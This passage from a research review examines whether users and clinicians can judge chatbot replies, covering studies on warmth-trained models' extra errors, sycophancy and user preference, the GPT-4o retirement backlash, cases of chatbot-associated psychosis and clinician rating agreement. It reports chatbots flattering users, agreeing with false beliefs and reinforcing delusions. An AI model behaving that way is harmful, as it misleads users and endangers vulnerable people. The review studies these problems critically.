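Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's probability, so that answers with a low probability were worded as uncertain. People's calibration and discrimination both improved. Developers could train chatbots to write this way, but it didn't help people choose better answers on the multiple-choice questions, because they lacked the knowledge to do better than the model. Across those experiments, people accepted the model's answer 82% of the time. When they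 overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a similar result for confidence scores shown on screen. The scores made people's trust more realistic but didn't improve their decisions, because people couldn't tell which of two answers with the same score was wrong.

### Does making a model warmer make it less accurate?

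Users could learn to ignore a chatbot's warmth if it were unrelated to accuracy. A worse possibility is that warmer chatbots are less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this on five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Meta's Llama. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies to be warmer while keeping the same content. They then fine-tuned the five models on the results, meaning they trained the finished models further on this small set of examples.

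The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. Training them to be warmer raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. On average, the warm models' error rate was 7.4 points higher than the original models'. The gap widened to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to 12.1 when the user combined an emotional remark with a false belief. In one example, a user who felt down about everything said he thought the Earth was flat. The original model corrected him, while the warm one sympathised and agreed.

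General tests of knowledge and mathematics mostly did not detect the change. Only the smallest model did noticeably worse on either, and the warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before. An expert who relied on those tests would have approved the warm models.

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever examples it uses, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, terse style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. They concluded that warmth probably caused the warm models' additional errors.

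Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They trained three models on warm replies from a larger set of the same kind of conversations and, for comparison, on the original replies. Training on the original replies lowered scores about as much as warm training, and sometimes more. On the test of common misconceptions, Llama fell from 74% to 65% with either version. On trivia, a DeepSeek model lost 14 points with the original replies and 5 with the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the declines to the mismatch between long chats in the training data and short factual questions in the tests.

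Their objection is a good one, because rewriting replies to be direct and concise may improve accuracy by itself, so a cold rewrite isn't a neutral comparison. Most of the damage disappeared when they trained the models on examples closer to the test tasks, but warmth may still have played some part. On a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, scores fell by 23, 9 and 13 points in the three models trained on warm replies to every task. When the training fitted the tone to the task (plain for mathematics, firm for disagreements, warm for emotional support), the scores changed by −8, +20 and −6 points. The test has only 125 questions, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but all three models did worse when trained to be warm on every task than when the tone fitted the task.

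*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes training that made models both warmer and safer, with a modest loss on a general knowledge test. So how much accuracy a model loses seems to depend on how its developer makes it warmer. Users can't tell from a chatbot's warmth whether the developer tried to protect its accuracy.

### Do people prefer a chatbot that agrees with them?

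*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measured how often 11 models took the user's side. The test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that the writer behaved badly in every one of these posts, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

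The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. One version had instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other had the opposite instructions. People who got the agreeable version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more willing to use it again.

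Worse, they didn't seem to notice the bias. The preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that users of the two versions were about equally likely to describe the chatbot with words like "objective" and "fair". In another of the three experiments, people trusted a reply less when they thought AI had written it, but the reply influenced them just as much.

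These results show that a chatbot's verdict can influence people. They are weaker evidence that people prefer flattery to honesty, because the experiments had no neutral version. They compared a flattering chatbot with one that condemned the user after hearing one side of the story, which people were unlikely to like. Cheng and colleagues did try neutral replies, but found that people often read them as approval. In the live conversations, nobody knew who had been in the wrong, so some of those who felt more justified may have been right.

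Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, made a fairer comparison using a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini. They tested four versions: an accuracy-first one told to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, an ordinary one with no added instructions, a mildly sycophantic one and a heavily sycophantic one. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6% and the heavily sycophantic one 8.7%. In two further studies, about 400 people discussed policy questions or got feedback on emails they had written. They rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and trusted it less than the ordinary one.

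The heavily sycophantic version got no higher ratings than the ordinary model, which suggests that developers gain little from extra flattery. Its ratings were not significantly lower either, even though it gave in to almost any pressure. This may be partly because people were discussing opinions and emails, where they had few factual errors to catch. With about 50 people per version in each study, Naveed and Fain could also have missed modest differences. The version people used had no detectable effect on how often they changed their opinions or how good their emails were, so the harm Cheng and colleagues found may be limited to more personal subjects.

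People notice flattery when there is enough of it. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants read replies to personal and work conflicts at five levels, from critical to extremely flattering, and correctly saw the later levels as more sycophantic. Ratings rose from the critical replies to the neutral or mildly affirming ones, then fell in most conditions once the flattery became heavy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions of ChatGPT and found users who had stopped trusting its feedback because it would validate any position. These complaints appeared in only about 1.3% of discussions, but people who never noticed the flattery would not have posted about it.

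Users can mistake a chatbot that agrees with them a little too often for a fair one, even if constant praise might annoy them. The effects of sycophancy may also build up outside the conversation. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one that offered several perspectives, and found that over time the sycophantic one made dealing with other people seem to take more effort. A user affected this way would have reason to rate the chatbot highly, because it had become easier to deal with than other people.

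### Did newer models lose their empathy?

GPT-4o's retirement tested users' judgement on a large scale. According to Keeman and Keeman, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in August 2025, then temporarily brought GPT-4o back for paying users after a backlash. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement in January 2026, thousands of people protested under the hashtag #keep4o. They described GPT-4o as warm and understanding and its successors as cold, robotic and soulless. Many said the newer models had "lost their empathy".

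Keeman and Keeman tested this with 14 conversations written by a clinical psychologist. Eight were about mental health problems such as panic attacks and suicidal thoughts, and six were of the kind people have with a companion chatbot. Each had ten scripted user messages. The researchers ran each conversation five times with GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, which produced 210 conversations and 2,100 replies. An automated judge, a language model given written criteria, scored every reply from 1 to 10 on six qualities. In the table, *p* is the chance of seeing differences at least this large if the models were the same.

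| Quality | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 | 0.115 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 | 0.001 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 | < 0.001 |
| Reliability | 8.93 | 8.77 | 8.67 | 0.016 |
| Consistency | 9.70 | 9.66 | 9.66 | 0.142 |
| Keeping boundaries | 9.91 | 9.83 | 9.89 | 0.062 |

Empathy hardly differed between GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini was better at recognising a crisis but more likely to give advice it should have left to a professional. The overall score, a weighted average of all six measures, did not differ significantly, so anyone who looked only at that score would have missed both changes.

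GPT-4o also did worse at some moments than its averages suggest. In one script, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm is in acute distress. GPT-4o's score for crisis detection fell to 3.6 in the second and third exchanges, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. In another, a lonely retired person grows dependent on the chatbot. GPT-4o's score dropped from 10 to 4 by the eighth exchange, while GPT-5-mini's barely changed. GPT-4o did better on panic attacks, scoring 9.68 for advice safety compared with 7.64 for GPT-5-mini.

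Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook a change in safety for a loss of empathy. Their evidence on crisis detection is fairly strong, since the gaps are large and appear in several scripts. Their claim that empathy stayed the same is much weaker.

The empathy scores were so near the top of the scale that there was little room for a difference, so failing to find one doesn't prove that the models were equally empathetic. In the mental health conversations alone, the newer models scored slightly higher on empathy (8.92 and 8.91, against 8.80 for GPT-4o), a difference that chance would not easily explain (*p* = 0.023). This is the opposite of what the protesters said, but it is also hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing changed.

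The judge was the researchers' own product, EmpathyC, from a company Michael Keeman founded. They disclose this and say they had not yet compared its scores with those of human clinicians. EmpathyC's definition of empathy includes validating and reflecting the user's feelings. Gueorguieva and colleagues found that language models do this in nearly every reply, so a judge that rewards it would give high marks to formulaic replies as well as to those that show real insight.

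All three models also received the same instruction to be "warm, helpful, and honest" about their limitations. The comparison therefore measures how warm each model can be on request more than its default behaviour, which is what Keeman and Keeman say it measures. If the newer models were colder only when nobody asked for warmth, the instruction would have hidden the difference.

Finally, the study didn't test what most of the protesters were using. GPT-5-mini was a smaller version of GPT-5, and the researchers used it through OpenAI's interface for programmers, without ChatGPT's own instructions, memory or voice. Many of those who still had GPT-4o in January were presumably paying users, who would have been moved to GPT-5.2.

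#### What the users may have noticed

People who had talked to GPT-4o for months had seen a lot that a ten-message script can't reproduce. The scripted user sends the same next message whatever the chatbot replies, so the study couldn't measure rapport between them. It also didn't score humour, rhythm, or willingness to play along with a story, and users could have noticed changes in any of these.

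Users may also have missed being agreed with. GPT-4o had a reputation for flattery, and in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made the flattery worse. Keeman and Keeman didn't score sycophancy. In Naveed and Fain's experiment, people found a more accurate and less agreeable version of the same model less respectful. A newer model that contradicted users more often could therefore have seemed cold even if it recognised their feelings just as well.

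A third possibility comes from the crisis scores. A chatbot that is more alert to danger will sometimes bring up suicide with a user who only wanted to complain about her week. She could reasonably find this intrusive. But the same behavior could protect the teenager in the script, and the user couldn't learn that from her own conversations.

Keeman and Keeman instead favor the explanation that GPT-4o was less predictable and people remember its best moments. This is psychologically plausible, but their data give it little support. The models differed significantly in how much their crisis-detection scores varied, but the researchers report no such difference for empathy, and o4-mini's empathy scores varied more than GPT-4o's.

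The protesters were probably right that something had changed, and they were in a better position than the researchers to know how the change felt. But they couldn't see that the model they missed had been worse than its replacement at detecting a crisis. Users may remember a chatbot as kind without realizing that it overlooked their crisis.

### Do worry, warnings or experience help?

The public is worried about chatbots: in the Pew survey of June 2026, about twice as many Americans thought they hurt lonely people as thought they help. Other surveys that year asked whether people felt dependent or manipulated. But none of these questions tests whether someone can tell a safe reply from a dangerous one, and worrying more doesn't necessarily improve that ability. Steyvers and colleagues' two measures, calibration error and discrimination, show why. Suppose a user gives every answer a 90% chance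 of being right, when only half are. Her calibration error is 40 points. If a news story then frightens her into giving every answer a 50% chance, her calibration error falls to zero, but her discrimination is still 0.5. She now trusts the chatbot the right amount on average but is no better at telling which replies to ignore.

Warning labels seem to have a similar effect. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk about a real conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some saw no label. Others saw a banner throughout the conversation saying that the chatbot was AI, that it might also agree with them when they were wrong, or that such agreement had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

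The plain AI label had no detectable effect on any outcome. The two stronger labels reduced trust slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, and made people a little less inclined to return. They didn't make people feel any less understood or cared for, and they didn't significantly change how far people thought they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends. A small benefit is still possible, because the margins of error extend just past 0.15 standard deviations, which the researchers set in advance as the smallest effect worth having.

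Legislators are considering such labels. If a banner makes people say they trust a chatbot less but they still take its side of the argument, regulators could think the problem is under control. Short lessons may not work much better. Ibrahim and colleagues cite an experiment in which a brief course on AI failed to reduce people's reliance on wrong advice from ChatGPT.

Experience with a chatbot helps people judge its reliability only if they learn whether its answers were right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people tricky questions about science, logic and probability, then let them discuss five of the questions with a language model for up to five minutes each. In the first four conversations, the model always argued for the right answer with some people and always for the wrong answer with others. People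 who were told the correct answer after each conversation soon came to follow the reliable model 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. People who weren't told the answers followed the reliable model 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Trust in the models also started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. In the last of the four experiments, people followed a language model's advice more often than another person's (83% against 65%), and flattery was the tactic most closely associated with persuading them. Jones and colleagues chose questions that people often get wrong, so users should do better on subjects they know. They should also do better when a mistake has an obvious result, such as a failed recipe or a program that won't run. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a study of 192 users,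 found that people who had encountered false answers adjusted their trust to the situation, but they could learn only from the errors they had caught.

Users can seldom check emotional advice against a correct answer. Someone who stops speaking to her sister after a chatbot agrees that she was wronged may never hear the other side, and if she feels better that evening, she will probably think the advice was good. Each new model also makes some of what she has learned about the old one out of date.

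## What can clinicians recognise in their patients and in chatbot replies?

Clinicians see some of the people badly harmed by a chatbot's advice, and they have training that most users lack. Since 2025 they have learned to recognise one pattern, in which a patient's delusions grow during long conversations with a chatbot. They can't yet say how often this happens or which chatbot versions make it more likely. When they rate replies, they agree fairly well on whether the chatbot did something specific, such as asking about suicide, but much less on how good or safe the reply is overall.

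### From a warning to hospital records

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions (fixed false beliefs) or hallucinations. In 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard warned in an editorial that chatbots could trigger it in vulnerable people. Dolan (2025) recalls in *ChatGPT psychosis?* that the idea sounded speculative at the time. According to the literature review *The Parallel Consultation*, Østergaard reasoned that conversations with chatbots feel real while few people understand the technology behind them, which leaves room for paranoia.

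Newspapers and magazines began describing cases in May 2025, and psychiatric journals followed later that year. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025), one of the first clinical reports, describes "Ms. A", a 26-year-old medical professional with depression, anxiety and ADHD but no history of psychosis or mania. Badly short of sleep after a long spell on call, she asked GPT-4o whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace him. But it also listed traces he had left online, told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging, and assured her that she wasn't crazy. Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, believing she could talk to him. She recovered within a week on an antipsychotic.

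Pierre and colleagues read her chat logs and concluded that ChatGPT had helped the delusion to form. Televisions can also feature in delusions, but unlike chatbots, they don't respond to what a person says.

In *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference*, Østergaard (2026) has since described a patient whose illness had fewer other possible explanations. The man, in his twenties, began using ChatGPT heavily for his master's thesis and later discussed his private life with it. Over eight weeks he developed severe mania, a state of abnormally high mood and energy. He believed he had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from the American tariffs of April 2025, and ChatGPT's replies consistently supported this belief. Neither he nor his family had any history of mental illness, and doctors found no drug use or physical disorder. Seven months after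 leaving hospital he was well and working full-time.

Case reports can't show how common the problem is, so psychiatrists turned to hospital records. Østergaard's group screened the records of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. They searched notes up to June 2025 for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings, and found at least one of these terms in the notes of 126 patients. For 38 of them, the notes suggested that a chatbot might have done harm, most often by feeding delusions (11 patients). For 32, the notes described uses that seemed constructive, such as seeking company when lonely.

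A larger American study followed in October 2026. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee searched their records after noticing more patients with AI-related delusions. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched notes from December 2022 to April 2026 for AI-related words, kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, and read the remaining notes by hand. This left 73 of the 215,712 patients who had received mental health care.

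These patients fell into three groups. In the first, chatbot use had made the psychosis worse. In the second, patients had used chatbots for neutral tasks, such as looking up recipes. In the third, AI featured in a delusion but the notes recorded no chatbot use.

| | Chatbot use worsened psychosis (28) | Neutral use (17) | AI in a delusion only (28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First episode of psychosis | 17 (61%) | 3 (18%) | 8 (29%) |
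| Earlier psychiatric admission | 16 (57%) | 14 (82%) | 22 (79%) |
| Earlier outpatient treatment | 24 (86%) | 16 (94%) | 22 (79%) |

The 61% is the share of chatbot-related cases that were first episodes, not the share of first episodes that involved a chatbot. With only 28 patients, the true figure could plausibly be between about 42% and 76%. A first episode of psychosis also doesn't mean that the person was previously healthy. Of the 28 patients, 24 had already had outpatient treatment but only 11 had been psychotic before, so at least 13 of the 17 first-episode patients must have had some earlier psychiatric care.

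Bergson and colleagues classed only three patients as previously healthy people with new symptoms. They judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and had become the subject of the delusion in six. Clinicians may also ask new patients more about recent changes than they ask someone who has had schizophrenia for ten years, which would raise the share of first episodes.

The Vanderbilt cases amount to about one patient in 7,700, and the Danish delusion cases to about one in 4,900. Both figures include only cases that staff happened to write down, so they are poor estimates of how often chatbots worsen psychosis. Bergson and colleagues' rate of 0.013% is a share of patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's estimates of possible psychosis or mania among ChatGPT's users are shares of weekly users and of messages. The convergence that Bergson and colleagues report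 between their rate and OpenAI's estimates therefore means little.

### Do chatbots cause psychosis or attract people who are already unwell?

The best evidence of harm is in chat logs in which a chatbot encouraged a belief that then put someone in hospital. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose a plausible mechanism in which a user's vulnerabilities and habits of use interact with the chatbot's sycophancy and false statements. *The Parallel Consultation* describes a similar proposal, an "amplification spiral" in which the chatbot picks up the user's way of talking, tailors its replies to her and agrees with her. The user and chatbot then elaborate the belief together over many exchanges.

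Direct tests of chatbots support part of this account. Elaine Shen and colleagues gave psychotic prompts to several versions of ChatGPT. Every version gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies at a rate the researchers considered unacceptable in a clinical setting, according to Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations*. Such tests show that a chatbot can respond badly to a delusion, but they can't establish whether a bad response makes a healthy person ill.

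Sceptics can point out that most of the patients had other risk factors. Ms. A took a prescription stimulant, had hardly slept and described herself as prone to magical thinking. Delusions have long featured the technology of the day, so as chatbots spread, more delusions will feature them whether or not chatbots do any harm. Pierre and colleagues acknowledge that the recent news coverage might partly be a moral panic.

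The illness may also come before the heavy chatbot use. Someone entering a manic episode sleeps little and wants to talk, and a chatbot may be all that is available at four in the morning. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who was already finding coded messages in online media and taking an antipsychotic when he started spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. In a survey of young adults, those at elevated risk of psychosis were no more likely than others to have tried generative AI, but they were more likely to use it intensively and to treat a chatbot as a friend, therapist or partner. This could be because heavy use increases the risk or because people at risk find chatbots more appealing.

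Some cases of psychosis that follow chatbot use will be coincidence. Suppose, for illustration, that 25 in every 100,000 people develop a first psychosis each year. Then 100 million chatbot users would have 25,000 new cases a year even if chatbots had no effect, and many of those people would have been talking to a chatbot in the weeks before. Collecting more cases doesn't solve this problem. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) draws on 185 real-world reports, but these can't give a rate without a count of similar people who used chatbots in the same way and came to no harm.

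These explanations are compatible, since a chatbot can attract someone who is becoming unwell and then make them worse. Individual cases provide fairly convincing evidence that this happens, but the evidence that chatbots cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well is much weaker and comes from a handful of patients like Østergaard's. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) still lists both causation and the incidence of the condition as open questions, and notes that the published cases come mostly from rich, English-speaking countries.

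Psychiatrists disagree about the name for the same reason. Psychiatric News' *AI-Induced Psychosis* discusses a preliminary proposal for a new syndrome of that name. The name implies that AI causes the psychosis. UC San Francisco's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* explains that Pierre prefers "AI-associated psychosis", which doesn't imply a cause.

A chatbot can make an illness harder to treat even if it didn't cause it, so the origin of the illness may matter less to the treating clinician. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose mania was caused by drug use. The chatbot still appeared to reinforce his delusions, and it contradicted his doctors' advice.

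### Why the clinic is a poor place to see a changing cause

A psychiatrist usually knows only what the patient or the family tells her. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to an emergency department after a week of cold symptoms, total insomnia, confusion and bizarre behaviour. The parents had confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages to a chatbot, going back three months. The chatbot's replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. Without the phone, the doctors would have had little reason to suspect a chatbot. She also had a mild fever and a fast heartbeat, so they had to investigate a physical cause.

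Patients may also mention using a chatbot but not what they said to it. *The Parallel Consultation* calls these undisclosed details missing clinical evidence, which seems right, because "I use ChatGPT a lot" could describe a student revising for an exam or Ms. A looking for her brother.

Patients' notes seldom record the version of a chatbot, even when they name the product. The Vanderbilt notes identified the product as ChatGPT in 15 of the 28 cases. Bergson and colleagues had to use dates to consider the role of versions, and they found that 24 of the 28 cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. They link this to the model's known sycophancy, while acknowledging that their design can't establish a cause. The link is weak because more than half of the period they searched fell after that release, including months when GPT-5 and its successors had become ChatGPT's default. Over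 the same period, more people took up chatbots and more psychiatrists had reason to ask about them.

Ms. A's relapse shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of a new chatbot version, because her medication, sleep and model all changed in the same period. After her first admission, her outpatient psychiatrist stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant. She went back to ChatGPT, which had since switched her to GPT-5, and then lost sleep while travelling. She found GPT-5 "much harder to manipulate", and her delusions returned largely without its encouragement. Nobody can tell from this one case whether GPT-5 was safer and she relapsed for other reasons, or whether months of conversation had left her with a belief that could persist without a chatbot's support.

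Psychiatrists at a single clinic also see too few patients to notice a moderate effect. Suppose a clinic sees 200 first episodes of psychosis a year, half of them in chatbot users, and a new model raises users' risk by 10%. That adds about 10 cases a year. Chance would typically move the annual total by about 14 in either direction, so the psychiatrists would have no reason to suspect anything. The increase would take several years of figures to become visible, and by then the developer would probably have replaced the model.

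Publication adds a further delay. Østergaard's patient fell ill in the spring of 2025, and the report appeared in August 2026. In between, OpenAI added five new models to ChatGPT and retired GPT-4o. The report is still good evidence that a chatbot can reinforce a manic delusion for eight weeks, but a psychiatrist can't assume that the current version would do the same.

Better records would help, and UC San Francisco describes a plan with Stanford to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records. The comparison would show what the chatbot wrote and when the symptoms began. *Use of artificial intelligence chatbots among South London and Maudsley service users* sets out a study of how often clinical notes at the London NHS trust mention chatbots and whether chatbot use appears linked to worsening psychosis. Like the Danish and American studies, it is limited by what clinicians wrote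 down.

### How far clinicians agree about chatbots' replies

Clinicians can read a chatbot's replies and judge whether they are safe without waiting for patients to fall ill. Developers and researchers often treat these judgements as the standard that a chatbot should meet, but the standard is less reliable when clinicians disagree.

In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies to people in serious mental distress. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. They agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, a level of agreement OpenAI calls fair.

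How good that is depends on how often they would have agreed by luck. The usual correction is

agreement beyond chance = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If raters call half of all replies undesirable, they will agree 50% of the time by chance, and OpenAI's figures correspond to between 0.42 and 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. If they call only one reply in five undesirable, chance agreement is 68%, and the same figures correspond to between 0.09 and 0.28. We can't tell from the percentages alone which case is closer to the truth.

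*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) found very poor agreement among three psychiatrists who rated chatbot replies. They practised with a shared scoring guide for 90 minutes, then rated 360 replies from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. They scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as empathy and the likelihood of harm. The intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement, is roughly the share of variation in the scores that reflects real differences between the replies. It was 0.27 overall and ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 for the separate qualities. Values below 0.40 usually count as poor.

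The psychiatrists disagreed more about chatbot replies on suicide, self-harm and psychosis than about replies on ADHD. They disagreed most about "boundaries", or how clearly a reply states the chatbot's limits. One psychiatrist gave 92% of replies a 2 because she wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. When he gave a 4, she nearly always gave a 2. Both positions are reasonable, and more practice with the scoring guide would probably not have made them agree.

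Only three psychiatrists rated the replies in this study, which is very few. Intraclass correlation also falls when the replies are all of similar quality, as those of modern chatbots may well be, so a low value doesn't mean the psychiatrists disagreed widely on every reply. The paper describes its harm scales in two opposite ways, once with 5 as the best score and once with high scores meaning more harm, so it is unclear whether the strictest rater thought the replies dangerous or nearly harmless.

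Clinicians did much better in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026). Six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations about suicide risk, with three clinicians rating each conversation. All three gave the same rating about 75% of the time, and agreement corrected for chance was 0.77.

They probably agreed more mainly because they answered more concrete questions. Their form had 30 items, such as whether the chatbot asked at least one clear question about suicidal thoughts when it needed to. They also read whole conversations. They all worked for Spring Health, which developed the test, trained them and gave them feedback along the way, so a group of strangers might agree less.

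Even so, in the most common disagreement, one clinician chose the best rating, "best practice", and another chose the worst, "high potential for harm". The scoring rules partly explain this, because the worst thing a chatbot does on each dimension decides its rating. If one clinician thinks the chatbot should have given a crisis line and another thinks it didn't need to, an otherwise good conversation can get the worst rating from the first and the best from the second.

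#### What disagreement does to a test

Some disagreement is random, and a larger panel reduces it. If *r* is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of the average of *k* raters is

*kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With Jafari and colleagues' overall figure of 0.27, the combined ratings of three psychiatrists would have a reliability of 0.53. It would take nine psychiatrists to reach 0.75, the usual threshold for "excellent", and about 32 to reach it for boundaries. Few teams testing chatbots can afford 32 psychiatrists, least of all for every new version.

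A larger panel also can't settle a disagreement of principle. If half of all psychiatrists think a chatbot must say it is an AI and half don't, their average score may be a stable 3, which none of them would give. A developer could then improve its chatbot's score just by choosing different psychiatrists. Results from a test that relies on clinicians should therefore include who the clinicians were and how their scores were spread, as well as the average.

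Comparisons between versions are more reliable than absolute scores. A strict rater who judges both versions will be strict with both, so her strictness largely cancels out. OpenAI's finding that the updated GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o is therefore more believable than any claim that a given share of the updated model's replies is safe. But a new model can change how much the raters disagree. In Jafari and colleagues' study, the psychiatrists disagreed about boundaries more for GPT-5 than for any other model. In practice ratings, the clinicians in Bentley and colleagues' study were less consistent on chatbots with longer, more complicated replies.

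Clinicians can also agree on a rating and be wrong. When they rate a reply as harmful, they are predicting how it would affect someone they have never met, and Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinical judgement predicted suicide risk only slightly better than chance. The raters in these studies couldn't check their predictions, because there was no patient. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes harm as usually building up over days or weeks, and clinicians who rate single replies miss harm of this kind.

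### What clinicians should ask their patients

Professional bodies have mostly issued general warnings. Diel and colleagues mention statements from the American Psychological Association and the World Health Organization about using chatbots for mental health. Researchers have given more practical advice. Shen and colleagues want clinicians to ask patients about chatbot use routinely, and Bergson and colleagues think psychiatric assessments should include questions about it.

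*The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* turns this into a list a clinician can remember: AI use, why the patient uses it, attachment, reality and risk, and the effect on functioning. Pierre and colleagues add two warning signs, based on very few cases: immersion, when conversations with the chatbot crowd out contact with other people, and "deification", when the patient treats the chatbot as a superhuman intelligence or a god.

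The questions are about the patient and don't depend on a particular model, so a psychiatrist who learned them in 2025 can still use them in December 2026. A patient who has stopped sleeping and believes a chatbot has chosen her for a mission needs help, whichever version she talks to.

Shah and Morrin also advise clinicians to ask patients which models they use, for what purpose and how often. Knowing the model will rarely change the treatment, and many patients won't know which one they use. But if the clinician records the product, whether the patient pays for it and the dates of heavy use, researchers may later be able to work out the likely version from the developer's release notes. The Vanderbilt notes lacked these details, so Bergson and colleagues had to rely on the release date of GPT-4o.

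Advice about how chatbots behave goes out of date much faster. Bergson and colleagues cite simulations in which GPT-4o did particularly badly in long conversations, while GPT-5.2 Instant was more likely to challenge a delusion. A leaflet that says chatbots always agree with delusions would therefore be wrong about some chatbots. Telling patients that newer models are safe would be a worse mistake, because Ms. A went back into hospital while using one she had found harder to manipulate.

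## How old is published research by the time people rely on it?

A clinician who wants to know how chatbots behave will usually look for published research. By the time she reads a paper, the newest model tested in it may be anything from a few weeks to two years old, and the researchers may not have reported exactly which model it was or when they tested it. A ranking of chatbots can be out of date within weeks, but a finding about what patients leave out when they describe their symptoms may hold for years.

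### How far studies are behind the best models

Gringras and Salahshoor searched a large research database for papers on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026. Of 112,303 candidates, 18,574 tested at least one named model on a practical task, such as diagnosis or legal reasoning, and reported a numerical result. They used a language model to extract details from the abstracts, and from the full text of the 4,766 papers they could get in readable form. They checked the output against a sample they had coded themselves.

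For each paper, they worked out

capability gap = score of the best model available to the public at the time of the test − score of the best model the researchers tested

The scores come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models on a common scale. Across the 12,668 papers with enough information, the median gap to the best available model was 10.45 points. The best available model's score was rising by about 12.5 points a year, so the typical paper was about ten months of progress behind. Only 17% of papers tested the best model available.

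The gap also grew by 4.07 points a year, about a third of the rate at which the best models improved. Researchers moved to newer models, but not fast enough to keep up.

The exact figures depend heavily on guesswork about dates. Only 18.4% of the full texts said when the tests took place. For the other papers, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that the researchers ran their tests 180 days before publication, or on the day of the model's release if that was later. They also tried other assumptions:

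| Assumed time from test to publication | Median gap (points) | Growth per year (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.84 | 6.03 |
| 90 days | 12.63 | 5.12 |
| 180 days | 10.45 | 4.07 |
| 270 days | 7.74 | 3.07 |
| 365 days | 3.83 | 1.83 |

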